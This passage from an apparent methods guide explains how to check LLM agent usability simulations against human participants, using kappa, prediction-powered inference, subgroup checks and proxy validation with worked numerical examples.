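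Testing the second claim requires several pairs of designs that people have already tested, perhaps in the company's earlier studies. An agent that guessed at random would pick the same winner as people in all five of five pairs only 3% of the time, and in at least four of five 19% of the time.

Some of these pairs should be designs that people used equally well. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace participants in behavioural research with models. In one comparison it cites, covering 156 published studies, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. An agent may likewise prefer one of two designs that work equally well for people.

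Small differences are also harder to predict. In another study that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. They conclude that a model's ranking contains less information than it appears to. If an agent ranks five drafts, a tester might reasonably drop the worst but shouldn't assume the first is better than the second.

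### Equal success rates with different failures

Suppose ten agent runs and ten people attempt four tasks on the shop's website:

| Task | Agent successes | Human successes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cost of a return | 10 | 4 |
| Change a delivery address | 10 | 9 |
| Apply a voucher | 3 | 9 |
| Cancel an order | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

The agent and the people both succeed 75% of the time, but a designer who had only the agent's results would start by fixing the voucher page, where people do well, and would not change the returns page, where they have trouble.

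Kappa reveals the mismatch. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), another study of image models, gives a form that works when several people attempt each task:

kappa = 2 × Cov(m, p) / (1 − pe)

Here m is the agent's success rate on each task and p is people's. The covariance, Cov(m, p), is the average of m × p minus the product of the two averages, or 0.5325 − 0.5625 = −0.03. Chance agreement, pe, is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Kappa is twice the covariance divided by 1 − pe, or −0.06 / 0.375 = −0.16. A negative value means the agent tends to fail on tasks where people succeed.

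Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and even in a larger test the failures may overlap by luck. Suppose the agent fails 5 of the 50 pairs given to both, and people fail 13. If the failures were unrelated, both would fail about 1.3 of the same pairs on average. The chance of three or more shared failures is about 10%, and the chance of five is below 0.1%. For larger tests, *HumanVQA* (2026) simulates responders that make as many errors as the model but in random places, which shows how much overlap to expect from luck.

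People don't agree perfectly with one another either, so the agent's kappa needs to be compared with a person's. In *HumanVQA*, where people and models answered questions about pictures, the best models reached a kappa of about 0.4 with the human consensus. One person's kappa with the other participants was 0.63 in one viewing condition and between 0.37 and 0.51 in the others. A kappa of 0.4 may therefore be well below the human level on one kind of task and equal to it on another.

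An agent's agreement with people has to be measured the same way as people's agreement with each other. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.48 between GPT-5.4's judgments and the majority vote of human experts. It divides this by 0.724, the average kappa between human experts, and concludes that the model reaches 67% of human agreement. But a majority vote is usually less erratic than one expert's opinion, so it is easier to agree with. This probably makes the model look better than it is. A fairer test would compare the model with each expert separately, or each expert with the majority of the others.

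Kappa can also be low because nearly all outcomes are the same. In *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), reviewers usually agreed, but kappa was about 0 because their ratings were so lopsided. Some researchers therefore add Gwet's AC1, as *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) does. AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two success rates.

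AC1 is a poor measure of how well an agent locates problems, though. If an agent completes all 50 tasks and a person completes 40, kappa is correctly 0, but AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.76. When most tasks have the same outcome, adding harder tasks helps more than changing the measure.

### Correcting many agent results with a few human ones

A tester who knows how far the agent is off on a few tasks can correct its results on the rest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. For a success rate, it works as follows:

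corrected rate = agent's rate on the large set − (agent's rate on the small set − people's rate on the small set)

Suppose the shop chooses its 50 shared pairs at random and gives each to a different person. The agent succeeds on 92% of the other 400 pairs and on 90% of the 50. People succeed on 74% of the 50. The agent's success rate on the shared pairs is 16 points higher than people's, so the corrected estimate for people is 92 − 16 = 76%.

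The correction removes the agent's bias on average, however large it is. Whether it also makes the estimate more precise depends on where the agent fails:

standard error = √(variance of (agent − person) / n + variance of agent / N)

Here n is 50, N is 400, and each result counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent's five failures are all among the 13 pairs where the person failed, the agent and the person differ on eight of the 50 pairs. The variance of their difference is 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.134, and the variance of the agent's results is 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.074. The standard error is √(0.134/50 + 0.074/400), or about 5.4 points. If the failures are unrelated, the two differ on about 15 pairs and the standard error rises.

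| | Standard error | Worth as much as |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 6.2 points | 50 people |
| With the agent, failures overlap | 5.4 points | 67 people |
| With the agent, failures unrelated | 7.6 points | 33 people |

In the last case, the shop would do better to ignore the agent, even though its success rates are the same as in the case above. More agent runs would hardly help. With 4,000 extra pairs instead of 400, the standard error for overlapping failures would fall only from 5.4 to 5.2 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 human results.

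The method assumes that the 50 pairs come from the same pool as the 400. If the designers picked 50 pages they were worried about, the gap may be larger there than elsewhere. The human participants also have to resemble the customers, since the method corrects for the agent's errors but not for recruiting the wrong people.

### Giving the agent less weight

A later version of the method avoids most of the harm from an uninformative agent. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ:

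corrected rate = people's rate + λ × (agent's rate on the large set − agent's rate on the small set)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the agent. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. The best weight is

λ = Cov(person, agent) / [(1 + n/N) × variance of agent]

In the shop's test, λ is about 0.9 if the failures overlap, and the estimate stays at about 76%. If the failures are unrelated, λ is 0 and the estimate is 74%, the same as the estimate from people alone.

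*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with small samples, *PPI++* intervals can be less precise than classical ones, although *PPI++* describes them as intervals that "always improve on classical intervals". The tester has to estimate λ, the weight given to the agent's results, from the same few people, and an error in λ can lose more precision than the agent adds. For normally distributed data, the tuned method helps only if the correlation between agent and human results exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of people. This threshold is 0.14 with 50 people and 0.35 with ten.

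Using the same people to set the weight and estimate the rate can also make the intervals too narrow. In one test on protein data with 20 human-checked items, such intervals contained the true value 87% of the time, less often than ordinary ones. Mani and colleagues avoid this by splitting the sample in half, setting the weight on one half and estimating the rate on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. The required correlation then rises to 0.21 with 50 people and 0.58 with ten. In the shop's test with overlapping failures, the correlation is 0.56, which is easily high enough with 50 people but slightly too low with ten. These thresholds are only approximate because successes and failures aren't normally distributed.

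In real studies, adding model predictions to human data has produced only small gains. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions raised the effective size of the human sample to at most 11,275. In two surveys with 100 human answers, the gain was at most 14%. They also ask whether a researcher with enough human data to measure the model's bias would be just as happy with the human data alone.

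The method probably isn't worth using for most small usability tests, since reducing the standard error from 6.2 to 5.4 points will rarely change a decision. It is more attractive when each participant is expensive to recruit, as with surgeons or people with a rare disability, and the agent is already known to fail where they do.

### Checking each user group

A correction based on the average gap between the agent and people can be wrong for every subgroup. Suppose 25 of the shop's participants are under 60 and succeed on 84% of their pairs, while the other 25 are older and succeed on 64%. The average is 74%, as before. If the agent succeeds on 90% with either kind of persona, it is six points too high for younger customers and 26 too high for older ones. Subtracting 16 points from both gives 74%, which is 10 points too low for the younger group and 10 too high for the older one. Seshadri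 and colleagues found a gap of this kind between dialect groups.

Hullman and colleagues explain that high overall accuracy doesn't prevent this, because errors that vary with the characteristic under study distort the comparison between groups. They cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet an estimate based on its labels was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Their review also found that models may be less accurate, or give responses that vary too little, when they represent older people and groups with less presence on the internet.

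Comparing groups takes more people than estimating an overall result. With 25 people in each group, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 24 points, so it could be due to chance. The shop would need about 70 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. A team that can't recruit that many could test only the group it expects to have the most trouble and limit its claim to that group.

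### Whether more agents can replace people

Running an agent 50 times costs little, but the runs are not equivalent to 50 participants. Sharma and colleagues claim that a few AI personas will find most usability problems. In the Walmart study behind this claim, they compared five personas for Canada and eleven for Mexico with a benchmark of 150 people. The benchmark drew on moderated tests, in which a researcher guides the participant.

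Both people and personas worried that the "Quick Add with AI" button would add the wrong brand, preferred suggestions to automatic additions, were unsure how the button differed from ordinary search, and thought it would mainly help mobile shoppers. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a well-designed set of personas can approximate the diversity of roughly 100 users, and suggest that using personas could cut spending on research vendors by over 90%.

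Four shared themes are weak support for this. Worry about getting the wrong brand is an obvious response to a button that adds groceries automatically, and a single persona might have raised all four themes. The researchers also did not count separate problems.

Sharma and colleagues also report differences that matter for finding problems. Human participants paused, reread parts of the screen and explored alternatives, while the personas gave tidy reasons for their hesitation. Some people reacted to prices or familiar brands, which the personas did less. They recommend using the personas for early direction rather than as a replacement for people.

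The discovery formula fails in a predictable way if the model can't encounter some of the problems. Let v be the share that it can encounter:

share found = v × [1 − (1 − L)^n]

Suppose a site has 50 problems and 40% of them are invisible to the model, perhaps because they occur only when a user forgets or overlooks something. Then v is 0.6. If L is 0.31 for the visible problems, five runs find about 25 problems and 20 runs find all 30 visible ones. More runs can't raise the share found above 60%. The tester would see that new runs were finding nothing new and might conclude that the search was complete, even though 20 problems remained.

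If L is the same for every problem, five people would find about 42 of the 50. The 20 agent runs would have found about 25 of those 42, which gives an estimate of 60% for v. By comparing the two lists problem by problem, the tester can get an idea of what the agent misses, which isn't possible from the agent's results alone.

The example favors the agent because it assumes that the runs are independent. Kuric and colleagues planned to combine several runs of each first-click test but used single runs instead, because three trial runs had given almost the same results. Extra runs help measure how consistent the agent is, but once they stop producing new results, the money is better spent on testing a few more people.

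### Checking a simulation when no people are available

A new company may have no users to recruit. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (Maiorano, August 2026) proposes checking simulated feedback against public complaints instead. A model plays a persona doing a task and reports one problem, which it assigns to one of ten categories, such as navigation, errors or slowness. The tester sorts app reviews, customer-support tweets or reported software issues into the same categories and measures how well the two sets match.

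One measure lists the most common categories in each set, then divides the number of categories on both lists by the number on either list. The score is misleading when the lists include too many of the categories. Maiorano used the top eight of ten, and any two such lists must share at least six, so the lowest possible score is 0.6, and many of the results were exactly that.

The other measure compares the amounts in each category:

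overlap = Σ min(S, P) / Σ max(S, P)

Suppose the problems found in the simulation are 80% navigation and 20% errors, while those in the reviews are 20% navigation, 50% errors and 30% slowness. The overlap is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. Shares work better than raw counts for this comparison, because counts from thousands of reviews would overlap little with counts from 60 simulations even if the mix of problems were identical.

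In Maiorano's main tests, the best method of sorting the texts gave overlaps of only 0.087 to 0.128 on three collections of app reviews. When Maiorano resampled the data 50 times, all three overlaps fell to 0. GPT-4.1 assigned nearly every problem to navigation, although slowness and errors dominated one set of reviews. GPT-5.2 failed to follow the required format in every condition.

The mismatch may come partly from the choice of complaints. The simulated personas adjusted threshold sliders in a specialised tool, while the reviews covered apps such as Tinder. People who write reviews also tend to mention crashes and delays, which a model looking at a description of a screen can't experience. A company could make a fairer comparison by using complaints about a close competitor.

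Even a close match would only show that the simulation produces familiar kinds of complaint. It wouldn't show that people fail the same tasks, and Maiorano explicitly doesn't claim that it would. The protocol is more useful for catching a broken simulation, such as one that attributes every problem to navigation, before anyone acts on its results.

### Repeating the check

A correction applies only to the agent, prompt and design version used to measure it. Suppose the shop switches to a newer model that succeeds on 98% of the 400 pairs. Subtracting the old 16 points would give 82%, although the site is no easier for people than before. The shop should run the new model on the same 50 pairs. If it succeeds on 96% of those, the correction is 22 points and the estimate is still 76%.

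Repeating this check requires no new participants, because the human results remain valid as long as the site and its customers stay the same. If the model eventually succeeds on every pair, the corrected estimate equals the human rate, and the agent's results add no information.

When the design changes, people have to attempt the affected tasks again. The shop should also recheck a few pages it didn't edit, because renaming one menu item can send people to the wrong place elsewhere.

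The shop should keep its 50 pairs and the human results private. Hullman and colleagues warn that a model that agrees with people on material from its training data may not agree with them on new material. In a review they cite, only one of 53 studies had compared models with people on new scenarios. If the tester revises the prompt to match the human results on the 50 pairs, the final comparison needs a second set of pairs.

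### What to report

Readers can judge the result of an agent test only if they know how the tester got it. A report should include:

- the model, its version and its settings
- what the model saw, such as screenshots, page code or a list of clickable elements, and what it remembered from earlier screens
- the full prompts and personas, and whether the tester revised them after seeing human results
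- the number of runs per task, the limit on steps, and how the tester counted runs that broke down
- the number of people, how the tester recruited them, their age and relevant experience, and how many attempted each task
- the claim, the success criterion, and the comparison with people that supports the claim, with its margin of error.

Results for different models should be kept separate. Maiorano points out that pooled figures would have hidden GPT-5.2's breakdown. Zhou and colleagues also advise reporting behaviour, task outcomes and user ratings separately, because a simulated user may resemble people in one respect but not another.

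If the participants were first-time customers using desktop computers, the shop could report that about 76% of such customers would succeed on a typical task from its list, give or take 11 points. The test wouldn't support the same claim about the mobile site, or about customers over 60 as a separate group. Without human results, the shop could report only that the agent succeeded on 92% of the pairs.
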